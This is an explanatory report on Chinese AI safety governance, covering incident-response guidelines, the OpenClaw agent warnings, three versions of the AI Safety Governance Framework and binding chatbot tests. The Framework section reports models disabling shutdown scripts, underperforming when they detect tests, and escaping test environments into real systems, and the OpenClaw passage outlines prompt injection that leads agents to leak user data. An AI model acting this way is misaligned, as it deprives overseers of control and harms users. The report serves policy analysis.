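Two of these names differ from the law's. TC260 calls the first phase "emergency preparation" where the law has "prevention and preparedness", and its last phase is learning lessons rather than rebuilding. Both changes bring the guidelines closer to ordinary practice in computer security, where companies expect incidents and try to limit the damage. For preparation, TC260 refers providers to an existing standard on managing information security incidents. The guidelines include some prevention, such as secure configuration and defences against network attacks. But someone worried about catastrophe would put much more weight on preventing the first incident, since there may be no chance to learn from it.

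### Grading an incident

A hypothetical case shows how the guidelines work. Suppose a chatbot with 20 million users draws on recent web pages for its answers. During heavy rain, someone plants false pages online, and the chatbot begins telling people in one city that a dam upstream has burst. Users share its answers 150,000 times on social media, and thousands of people flee their homes. Nobody dies, but the provider loses three million yuan in revenue and refunds.

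The response team first chooses a category. Manipulated data caused the incident, but the harm came from false statements to the public, so the team would probably record it as a content security incident and note the cause.

Next it applies the three criteria. The service is important because millions of people use it and some rely on it in emergencies. The business loss is small for a company of that size. The social harm is serious because people fled and blocked roads that rescuers may have needed.

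The team could find numerical thresholds in the grading guide attached to the CAC's December 2023 draft rules on reporting cyber incidents. An incident normally reaches the top level, Level 1, if it causes a direct loss of over 100 million yuan, or if users repost harmful information from a hacked platform more than 100,000 times or view it more than a million times. The dam rumour caused far smaller losses but had enough reposts to qualify, so the team might start at Level 1, although planting web pages isn't quite the same as hacking the platform.

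The team could also argue for Level 2, because a false alarm in one city hardly threatens national security. The level determines which plan the team activates, but it would have to report the incident immediately either way, as it would for any incident at Level 3 or more severe. The team would then stop the chatbot from answering questions about the flood, remove the false pages from its sources, publish a correction and test the service before restoring it. Afterwards it might add questions about dam failures to its tests.

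Suppose the same chatbot gives one user accurate instructions for making a dangerous pathogen more contagious, and the user tells nobody. The incident has a category, because the answer is harmful content. But the service keeps running, the provider loses nothing and society has not yet suffered any harm. Unless the team counts harm that might follow, it could grade the incident at Level 4 and report it through the routine channel, even though it matters much more for catastrophic risk than the other incident.

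The criteria mostly measure damage, so they could miss a frontier model that is dangerous because of what it can do but has not yet caused harm. TC260 could fix this without changing the four phases, for example by classifying certain dangerous answers as Level 1 regardless of how much harm resulted.

The guidelines contain little else about frontier risks. Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, but none to other kinds of dangerous misuse or to loss of control. Trivium China covered the document under the headline *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). The draft's examples also suggest a focus on content. One concerns an AI system that gave misleading medical information, according to *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024).

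Concordia AI is nonetheless fairly optimistic, because companies that follow the guidelines will have response teams, drills and a channel to regulators that would help in a worse emergency. This optimism seems right for the response phase but less convincing for monitoring, because software that scans for forbidden keywords will not reveal that a model has learned to deceive its developers. Zhang and colleagues propose filling out the first two phases with frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities.

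### OpenClaw

In early 2026 the authorities had to deal with a real AI hazard from OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly. Like other agents, it uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's computer, such as answering email or managing files, and it needs access to the user's accounts and data to do this. Large numbers of Chinese users adopted it and called running it "raising a lobster", after its logo.

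The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first alert on 5 February, warning of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions. CNCERT issued a broader warning in mid-March, according to AI Safety in China. It covered misunderstood instructions, malicious plugins, known software flaws and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page. An agent that reads the page may obey them and send the attacker its user's data.

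A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could also be used to spread misinformation. The manual got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. Few official notices about software reach so many people, so the warnings worked well as public communication.

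State bodies also limited their use of the agent, which was consistent with the CAC's October 2025 guide on AI models in government. According to the summary accompanying CSET's translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, the guide warns agencies against adopting models carelessly and urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. An agent that an employee downloaded independently would not meet that standard.

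The agencies then moved from warnings to instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, focused on cloud providers, through which many people run the agent. It collected good practices and tested the security of the providers' services. Researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and supplied a patch. National guidelines on AI agents followed in May 2026.

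The table matches these steps to the phases in the Emergency Response Law. The agencies did not use these labels themselves.

| Step | Closest phase |
|---|---|
| Thirteen companies sign commitments on agent safety, early February | Prevention and preparedness |
| Vulnerability database alert, 5 February | Monitoring and early warning |
| CNCERT warning, mid-March | Monitoring and early warning |
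| State Security manual, a week later | Early warning, with advice on prevention |
| Limits in state bodies | Prevention and preparedness |
| Researchers disclose and patch a flaw | Response, on a small scale |
| CNCERT advice, TC260 draft guide and tests of cloud services | Lessons from the episode, used for prevention |

Most of the activity was in the first two phases. Monitoring mainly meant finding software flaws, which the vulnerability database and CNCERT had done for years. They could treat OpenClaw as one more insecure program, and their speed is evidence that China's cybersecurity agencies do this well. It is much weaker evidence that they could recognise a dangerous ability in the model an agent runs on.

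The gap of more than a month between the first two alerts is harder to judge. Coordination may have been slow, or CNCERT may have seen no need for a broader warning until more people were using the agent. A month is a reasonable time for telling people to update their software, but it would be very long if an agent were copying itself between computers.

The OpenClaw case barely tested the response phase. The steps taken were warnings, advice, voluntary tests and a patch, with no graded emergency and no central command. Officials therefore did not have to decide which ministry was in charge, order a company to shut down a popular service, or stop the copies already running on private computers. Users who ignored the warnings mainly risked losing their own emails and data. If the agent had been able to attack other people's systems without help, persuading most users to be careful would not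 have been enough.

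## What does the official AI Safety Governance Framework say about extreme risks?

In September 2026, TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the latest version of its catalogue of AI risks. It warns of a more dangerous kind of agent than OpenClaw, one that attacks other people's systems on its own initiative while carrying out a legitimate task. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, and each goes further on loss of control than the last.

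### The three versions

TC260 led the drafting of version 1.0 and gathered views from across the AI field, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. CNCERT organised the work on version 2.0. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and other research institutes and companies, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The CAC guided all three versions.

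None of them is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise companies. China Daily published an English version of his interview with state television as *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the Chinese transcript, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he compares the Framework to a ruler. Companies that need the CAC's approval for their products therefore have a reason to follow the Framework. Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules.

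| Version | Released | Drafting led by | Risk classes | New material on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Inherent, application | Future AI might seek power |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | CNCERT | Inherent, application, secondary | A sudden leap in intelligence; a principle of preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Inherent, application, secondary | Self-accelerating improvement; reports of models resisting shutdown |

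Each version starts with principles, sorts the risks into classes, and proposes technical countermeasures and broader governance measures. In version 3.0, inherent risks, such as hallucinations and poisoned training data, come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people misuse AI, or when agents and robots go wrong in use. Secondary risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and TC260 also puts AI escaping human control in this class.

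Version 1.0 had only the first two classes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Geopolitechs says it had three, but seems to be applying the later scheme to Version 1.0.

The governance measures include safety assessments, better standards and, in version 3.0, "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 also give advice for each stage of an AI system's life, from research to everyday use. The advice in 2.0 consists of more than 30 measures, such as keeping an earlier version of a model available in case the new one fails.

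### Loss of control

In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. According to The Straits Times, the committee described this as a risk of AI competing with humans for control. But Concordia AI found that the technical measures in version 1.0 mostly did not address frontier risks.

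Version 2.0 of the framework adds that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, larger than anyone expected. This makes the scenario harder to handle through early warning, because the leap could happen between one test and the next.

As countermeasures, the drafters adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and wrote in a new annex that humans should keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, they suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator halt the system at once. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, in an expert commentary that Sheehan and Singer cite, considered the extreme risks one of the most important updates and wrote that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. Such commentaries show how influential scholars read the document, but they are weaker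 evidence of what regulators will enforce.

In 3.0, TC260 treats part of the danger as already present. According to the preface, AI has begun to show self-accelerating progress, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control, but the preface says only that the question needs attention and vigilance.

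The document is more concrete about how models behave. A model may break rules to complete a task, gain system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people who test it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box describes three kinds of incident, citing industry reports:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down and carried on working, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
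- Some models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better result.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

The last kind closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped model in July 2026, though TC260 names no company and gives no figures for how often such things happen. It concludes that if models can hide their abilities from evaluators, a good test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe, and a monitoring system that relies on such results could fail to warn of danger.

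TC260 lists this behaviour as an inherent risk, alongside hallucinations. It lists autonomous cyberattacks by agents as an application risk and escape from human control as a secondary risk. Loss of control therefore appears in all three classes, each with its own countermeasures. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the problem as a distant effect on society that someone else should deal with.

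The classification is also relevant to interpreting Xi's July 2026 speech. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati doubted that it showed concern about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's aims match what its developers intended. Xi's reference to "inherent" risks was one sign that it might. Two months later, TC260 listed insufficient safety alignment during training as an inherent risk, because it can leave a model unable to absorb safety rules. The committee's experts clearly have alignment in mind when they use the word, but it is still uncertain whether Xi did.

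### Weapons and cyberattacks

Since version 1.0, the Framework has covered the risk that AI would help people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Version 2.0 adds that terrorists might get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answers.

The AI Safety Governance Framework calls this "loss of control" over weapons knowledge and capabilities. Here the phrase means people losing control of dangerous information, not of an AI system, so counting how often it appears in Chinese documents would be a poor measure of concern about AI escaping human control.

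One countermeasure in the AI Safety Governance Framework is to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. This would make a model less able to supply the information from memory. It would do much less against retrieval, the route the framework describes, because the model can look up the missing facts when a user asks for them. A developer would also have to filter the documents the model can reach, or train it to refuse.

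The preface to version 3.0 gives more prominence to cyberattacks. It lists the past year's new dangers as automated attacks on a larger scale, risks that spread from computer networks to the physical world, and self-accelerating AI. It doesn't list CBRN weapons, but the preface is about what has changed, so the omission doesn't show that TC260 now takes them less seriously.

According to version 3.0 of the framework, people without technical skill can now launch complex attacks by giving AI instructions in ordinary language, and could build weapons that attack networks autonomously. Traditional defences rely on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code, so they may fail against attacks that adapt. Uneven progress in AI could also upset the balance of cyber power between countries.

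This last concern is clearly about models like Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The day before TC260 released 3.0, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that these two models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Cyberattacks are the extreme risk that best fits China's existing priorities, because the most capable attackers might be foreign and TC260's main field is cybersecurity. The committee would have to look elsewhere for specialists in pathogens and self-copying models.

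### Xi's sentence, and the chips

Version 3.0's principle on loss of control keeps its 2025 heading, but the sentence TC260 has written under it closely follows Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. That sentence calls for laws as well as the three systems in the formula, and gives the same three purposes as Xi in the same order, ending with human control.

The heading predates Xi's known warnings about loss of control, so TC260's experts had chosen the subject before they could cite him on it. They added his words once these were available, and put before them a sentence of their own that identifies agents getting out of control as a prominent risk. An official can now present work on runaway agents as carrying out Xi's instruction, although the committee wrote the sentence about agents.

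In a single sentence of the introduction to the principles, TC260 calls AI innovation the "first task" (第一要务) and says that governance should begin and end with preventing and defusing risks. Further on, it calls for active research into consensus guidelines on AI's catastrophic risks. "Catastrophic" (灾难性) is a much stronger word than anything in the formula about monitoring, warning and response. But the call for research implies that the guidelines don't exist yet, and TC260 doesn't specify who should agree on them.

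TC260 also lists disruption of the AI supply chain as a safety risk. It writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global supply chain, which could cut others off from chips, software, tools and services. It classifies this as an inherent risk, alongside models deceiving their testers, though the two have little in common except that the term *anquan* can cover both.

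People with different aims can therefore cite the Framework. An industry official who opposes delaying releases can quote the "first task". A supporter of technological self-reliance can request funding for domestic chips as a safety measure. A researcher who wants to test whether models accept shutdown can point to the box of incidents and the principle on loss of control. Agencies concerned with political content can cite the warning in 3.0 that attackers can trick a model into producing illegal output.

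TC260 criticises closed models because only their developers decide on the safeguards, which outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. It also criticises open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards and developers cannot fix every copy. Most leading American models are closed and most Chinese ones are open, so a Chinese company can cite the criticism of closed models to defend its openness, and its critics can cite the criticism of open ones in reply.

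The Framework's breadth makes it easy for agencies to accept. It also means that a ministry that spends more on "AI safety" under the Framework might be testing frontier models, buying Chinese chips or improving its censorship.

### Grading the risks

Version 2.0 introduced a way of grading risks, so that regulators could require more of some systems than of others. The grade depends on three factors: what the AI is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. TC260 kept these factors in 3.0, and officials stressed at its release that safety measures should match the grade. Under 2.0, each sector's regulator was meant to adapt the scheme to its own field. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather high-level and bureaucratic.

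Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to balance the electricity supply of a province with 40 million people. The application is critical because a mistake could cut power to hospitals. The agent is also highly capable, planning several steps ahead without asking anyone, and it operates at a large scale. All three factors point to a high grade, so the regulator might want human approval of major switching decisions, a way to disconnect the agent immediately, and regular drills for running the grid without it.

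The company also uses the same model to draft replies to customers' complaints, and staff check each letter before sending it. The model is just as intelligent, but this application is much less dangerous, and a bad letter affects one household. This use would get a lower grade and lighter measures. One model can have several grades because each use is graded separately.

Judging risk by these three factors works well for ordinary products but less well for frontier risks. If a developer has just trained its most capable model, only 50 of its researchers might have access, and nobody might have applied it to anything yet. Two of the three factors, application and scale of use, would then suggest a low risk. Yet some of the incidents in 3.0 happened during testing, so a model can escape even at this stage. Scale is also a poor guide to the danger of weapons knowledge, because one malicious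 user is enough to cause harm.

Regulators could correct for this by grading each model on the factor where it scores highest, so that a very capable model would always face strict measures. They could also add another factor, such as whether the model can help to make weapons. The wording of 3.0 allows more factors, because its list ends with "and so on" (等).

### Agents

Version 3.0 treats agents and embodied AI, such as robots, as separate categories of application risk. Wen explained that agents' actions on computer networks now have consequences in the physical world. Agents also have their own annex, a risk management framework that takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, compared with three for the annex on grading.

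In the main text, TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

- Identity and permissions. An attacker steals an agent's credentials, or a user gives it more access than it needs.
- Reasoning and planning. The agent misunderstands what its user wants, drifts from the task, or ends up pursuing an attacker's goal.
- Tools. The agent relies on a plugin or service that someone has hijacked or poisoned.
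- Memory. Someone corrupts or steals what the agent has stored, which leads to bad decisions or leaks.

Most of these are familiar computer security problems, and several had already appeared in OpenClaw. They involve an attacker or a careless user more often than an agent that resists its operator. TC260 discusses deception and resistance to shutdown under inherent model risks, so a company that read only the passage on agents would miss the behaviour most relevant to loss of control.

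The committee has also published a 90-page report on agents. It identifies 11 threats and again concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI read as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. These measures are useful against both kinds of danger, because an operator who can interrupt a hijacked agent has at least a chance of interrupting one that has gone wrong by itself.

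The CAC and other agencies took a similar approach in their May 2026 guidelines on AI agents. They want developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users to keep the final decision. They also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

### From guidance to standards

The Framework is only guidance, so no version of it can set a binding threshold for dangerous capabilities or oblige a developer to stop training a model. The principles of 3.0 call for timely measures against risks to human survival, but the same clause covers harm to the public's legal rights and recommends nothing stronger for risks to survival. The principle on loss of control doesn't specify which capabilities to monitor, what result should cause alarm or which agency should act. Even the circuit breakers in 2.0 are a suggestion, and a developer that installed them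 could decide when a situation was extreme enough to use them.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed routine professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Outsiders would have a smaller role than under a proposal by the American company Anthropic, which wants independent monitors inside AI developers. China has made no such proposal, according to The Straits Times.

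The Framework has had more effect through the standards that followed it. TC260's January 2025 list of standards for implementing version 1.0 included work on frontier risks, as Concordia AI noted at the time, but standards on labelling AI-generated content were among the first completed. Labelling serves content security, which was already a priority, and it is easy to check whether a video carries a label. A standard on loss of control would need a reliable test of whether a model will accept shutdown when shutdown conflicts with its objective. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature in China and everywhere else, so TC260 would probably have found such a standard hard to write even if it had made it a priority.

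## Which rules already bind AI developers, and what do they test for?

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China already has to test it, mostly for illegal or politically forbidden content. This duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a binding rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies. The test questions and pass marks come from GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard that developers treat as compulsory. Neither document requires a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would refuse to shut down.

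### Who has to register

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot that answers written questions in Chinese and English. The Interim Measures apply because the service is open to the public in mainland China. Article 4 gives the company five duties:

- uphold "core socialist values" and exclude content such as incitement to subvert the state
- prevent discrimination
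- respect intellectual property and compete fairly
- respect other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- make the service transparent and its output accurate and reliable

Under Article 17, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. These duties are the legal basis of registration. The article leaves the content of the assessment to other state provisions, so the rule contains no test questions or pass marks.

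The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required an assessment for every public generative AI service, according to the Library of Congress (2023), but Article 17 of the final rules covers only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. That criterion is a poor guide to how dangerous the underlying model is. A chatbot open to everyone easily meets it, but a protein-design model with a few hundred users might not. Concordia AI reported that Chinese and American researchers got protein-design models to regenerate harmful proteins in up to 70% of attacks.

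The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The Hangzhou company could therefore train a much more powerful model and use it internally for years without registering it. In Science, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts describe the exemptions for research and for open-sourcing models as a way to encourage innovation. But these exemptions cover testing before launch and the release of open weights, two stages at which some frontier risks are greatest.

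### What the chatbot has to pass

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the full text of GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment. TC260 prepared the standard with about 40 organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some of the companies assessed under it helped write it. The standard's introduction states that it supports filing and registration, which explains why a recommended standard has so much force.

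The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups, which follow the five duties in Article 4 almost exactly. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
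| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and three quarters of them concern political values or discrimination. The company can choose the subjects of the other 870, which could include pathogens or cyberattacks but don't have to.

It also needs a set of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that avoids every sensitive topic will fail.

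| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

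Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 main test questions, and 62 of its answers contain one of the 31 risks. It scores 93.8% and passes. It also passes the refusal checks if it refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse and only 9 of the 300 it should answer.

Instructions for making a weapon have no category of their own. An assessor could count them as promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health or breaking another law. But because the pass marks are averages, they are a weak safeguard against rare and very harmful answers. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions the chatbot should refuse are about terrorism, which is the minimum, and it answers all 20 but refuses the other 480. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of those 20, so the chatbot would refuse about 96% of the sample and usually pass.

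The assessment also measures only what a chatbot will tell people. A dangerous capability evaluation would also cover what the model can do once someone has removed its tendency to refuse, which is fairly easy with an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues propose adding such evaluations to registration, and they see the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" requirements. The thresholds do show that regulators are willing to set numerical requirements, but so far these apply only to content.

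Under TC260's earlier requirements of February 2024, a company can carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it does the work itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legality must all sign the report. The company submits the report when it files.

After launch, the standard requires a developer to update its test questions at least once a month and its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week, and to repeat the assessment after important changes to the model. The Interim Measures require the developer to stop illegal output, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities. Regulators can inspect the service and, in serious cases, suspend it.

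Outsiders know less about how strictly regulators apply these rules. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET doubts that the more stringent measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. It cites the rules on personal information and copyrighted works in training data as examples of the detail the standard adds. A company could probably neglect those rules with less risk than the rules on political content, which anyone can check by asking the chatbot a question.

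### The lost passage on weapons

The 2025 standard replaced TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which did mention frontier risks. In the 2024 document, the committee told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

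This passage had little practical force even then, because TC260 put it in Chapter 4, among the general provisions, and the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8. A company could submit a complete report without having tested for any of these dangers.

The 2025 standard has the same 31 risks and pass marks but no longer includes the passage on long-term risks. Some additions are relevant to frontier safety, such as the requirement that developers regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Developers also need "model emergency management measures", though the standard doesn't specify what these should include. The government issued the standard on 25 April 2025, the day of the Politburo session at which Xi called for emergency response systems for AI. The drafters must therefore have included emergency measures before they could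 cite his speech.

The deletion does not necessarily mean that TC260 lost interest in extreme risks. The committee had put the same dangers into its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and may have thought that they belonged there. It also deleted an instruction to build only on third-party models that had been filed with the authorities, and a requirement to assess the supply chain for chips and software, even though that requirement served the leadership's goal of self-reliance. The committee may have been narrowing the standard to things that an assessor can check in a chatbot. A developer preparing for registration under the current standard will find nothing in it about weapons of mass destruction or self-replication.

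### What later rules cover

China's legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, and to improving ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. It combines development with security, as the leadership usually does. It is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and its duties fall on the government. Concordia AI reads it mainly as a policy signal, though an agency that wanted to monitor frontier models could now cite this law in addition to speeches.

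Research ethics rules apply earlier in development than the Interim Measures do. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects also need expert review. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", according to Concordia AI, and the final version removed that qualification. These reviews could in principle stop a dangerous experiment before anyone builds a product. Their effect on frontier research will depend on risk assessment standards that CAICT and another state institute planned to write.

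The most detailed of the new rules cover AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or romantic partner. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) calls them the world's first national regulation specifically for such services. Providers may not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence, or offer virtual partners to minors. They must also remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

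A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a companion service, makes major technical changes, or reaches either one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers eight areas, including training data, the kinds of people who use the service, and protection for minors and the elderly. User numbers are a sensible trigger for assessing a harm such as emotional dependence, which grows with the number of people exposed, but they would be a bad trigger for tests of weapons knowledge because one malicious user is enough to cause harm.

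The companion rules show that Chinese regulators are willing to restrict how a model behaves as well as what it says. The rules also require "early warnings" of excessive reliance, using language from Xi's formula for a danger that is far from catastrophic. They protect mental health and children, and Roeingh notes that observers have also linked the rules to the falling birth rate, since young people with virtual partners might be less likely to start families.

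Companies took these rules seriously. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service two weeks before they took effect, and Alibaba's Qianwen closed its own on the day they did. ByteDance's Doubao, which has roughly 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to another ByteDance app. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), so the companies probably worried less about the fine than about having to suspend a service or damaging their relations with the CAC.

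Enforcement has been weaker in other respects. The privacy policy of ByteDance's companion app states only that the app "may" verify users' ages, and minors can get around checks with someone else's identity card. The final rules were also weaker than the December 2025 draft, which would have required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user is considering suicide. The final rules instead require providers to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

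Rules for agents are less demanding. On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, issued joint guidelines. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the guidelines carry out the State Council's "AI plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through the economy.

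The guidelines cover recovery from improper behaviour and "operational loss of control", but set no pass marks like those in the chatbot standard. The CAC's explanation of the dangers was also fairly modest, mentioning privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and malfunctions (Science and Technology Daily, *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, 2026). More formal tests may follow, since TC260's report on agents proposes eight new standards, including one on security testing. The committee wants to prioritise six of them over the next one to two years.

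In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began building a safety benchmark for large models. According to Chen, the centre wanted a standard testing platform because it thought existing frameworks were inadequate. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will feed models large numbers of unusual inputs (fuzzing) and try to trick them into ignoring their safeguards (jailbreaking).

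The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2025 standard. The centre also helped draft that standard, so it is very likely building better tests for the same list. Stronger jailbreak tests would still be useful, because a model that criminals can easily trick into giving hacking advice is dangerous. But none of the six dimensions clearly covers a model's ability to make weapons, copy itself or deceive its testers.

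### Courts and a general AI law

Developers can also be held liable after harm occurs. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on how courts should decide AI disputes. It clarifies fault, platform liability and who has to prove what, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). The opinion relies on existing laws such as the Civil Code. Zhao observes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results in such cases.

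*China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that the opinion concentrates on matters of public concern such as deepfakes, leaks of personal information, price discrimination by algorithms and accidents involving self-driving cars. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms like these, because victims can identify themselves and sue. It works less well for catastrophes, because nobody can sue over a near miss and the damage from an epidemic could be many times what a developer is worth.

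China still has no general AI law. In April 2026, articles in state media argued that conditions for one were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Adding clauses to existing laws avoids much of this problem. Legislators can make a small change without first agreeing on how to define AI or which agency should be in charge, and the CAC and other ministries can work out the details in rules that are easier to revise. This approach also favours regulating risks that agencies already manage. The CAC could add chatbots to its work on online content in 2023, but no agency had a similar system for loss of control.

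Since then, the official position seems to have moved towards a general law. At the end of July, an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up an AI law and strengthen risk monitoring, and discussed AI's effects on the economy and employment, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. According to TMTPost's account of the same briefing, he wanted AI to be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. In August, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported.

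On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The commission also wants separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so a general law would probably supplement the specialised rules rather than replace them. Scholars have published at least four draft laws, including one from Zhejiang University in October, but the government has not adopted any of them.

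Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. These standards could matter more for frontier risks than the law itself, because they might apply to training and internal use, which the Interim Measures exempt. The measures that the legislature passed three days later did not include an AI law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The legislature amended 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law, and ratified the agreement establishing WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI cooperation organisation.

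### Which risks have binding tests

| Risk | Main instrument | Goal it serves | What a developer has to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Interim Measures, with the 2025 standard | National security and social stability | Numerical tests before registration |
| Emotional dependence | Rules on companions | Protecting children and mental health | A security assessment in eight areas |
| Unethical research | Ethics review measures | Ethics in science and technology | A committee's review before the project begins |
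| Agents going wrong | Joint guidelines of May 2026 | Spreading AI through the economy | No specified test |
| Weapons knowledge and loss of control | AI Safety Governance Framework | National security and human control | No specified test |

The leadership's priorities partly explain this order. Political content was the first area to get binding rules and has the most precise tests. Agents received guidance under a policy for spreading AI, which gave the agencies a reason to keep the burden on companies light. However, national security is also among the leadership's highest priorities and could easily justify tests for weapons knowledge, yet registration still doesn't require them. Self-reliance is another high priority, but TC260 removed the chip supply chain from its requirements.

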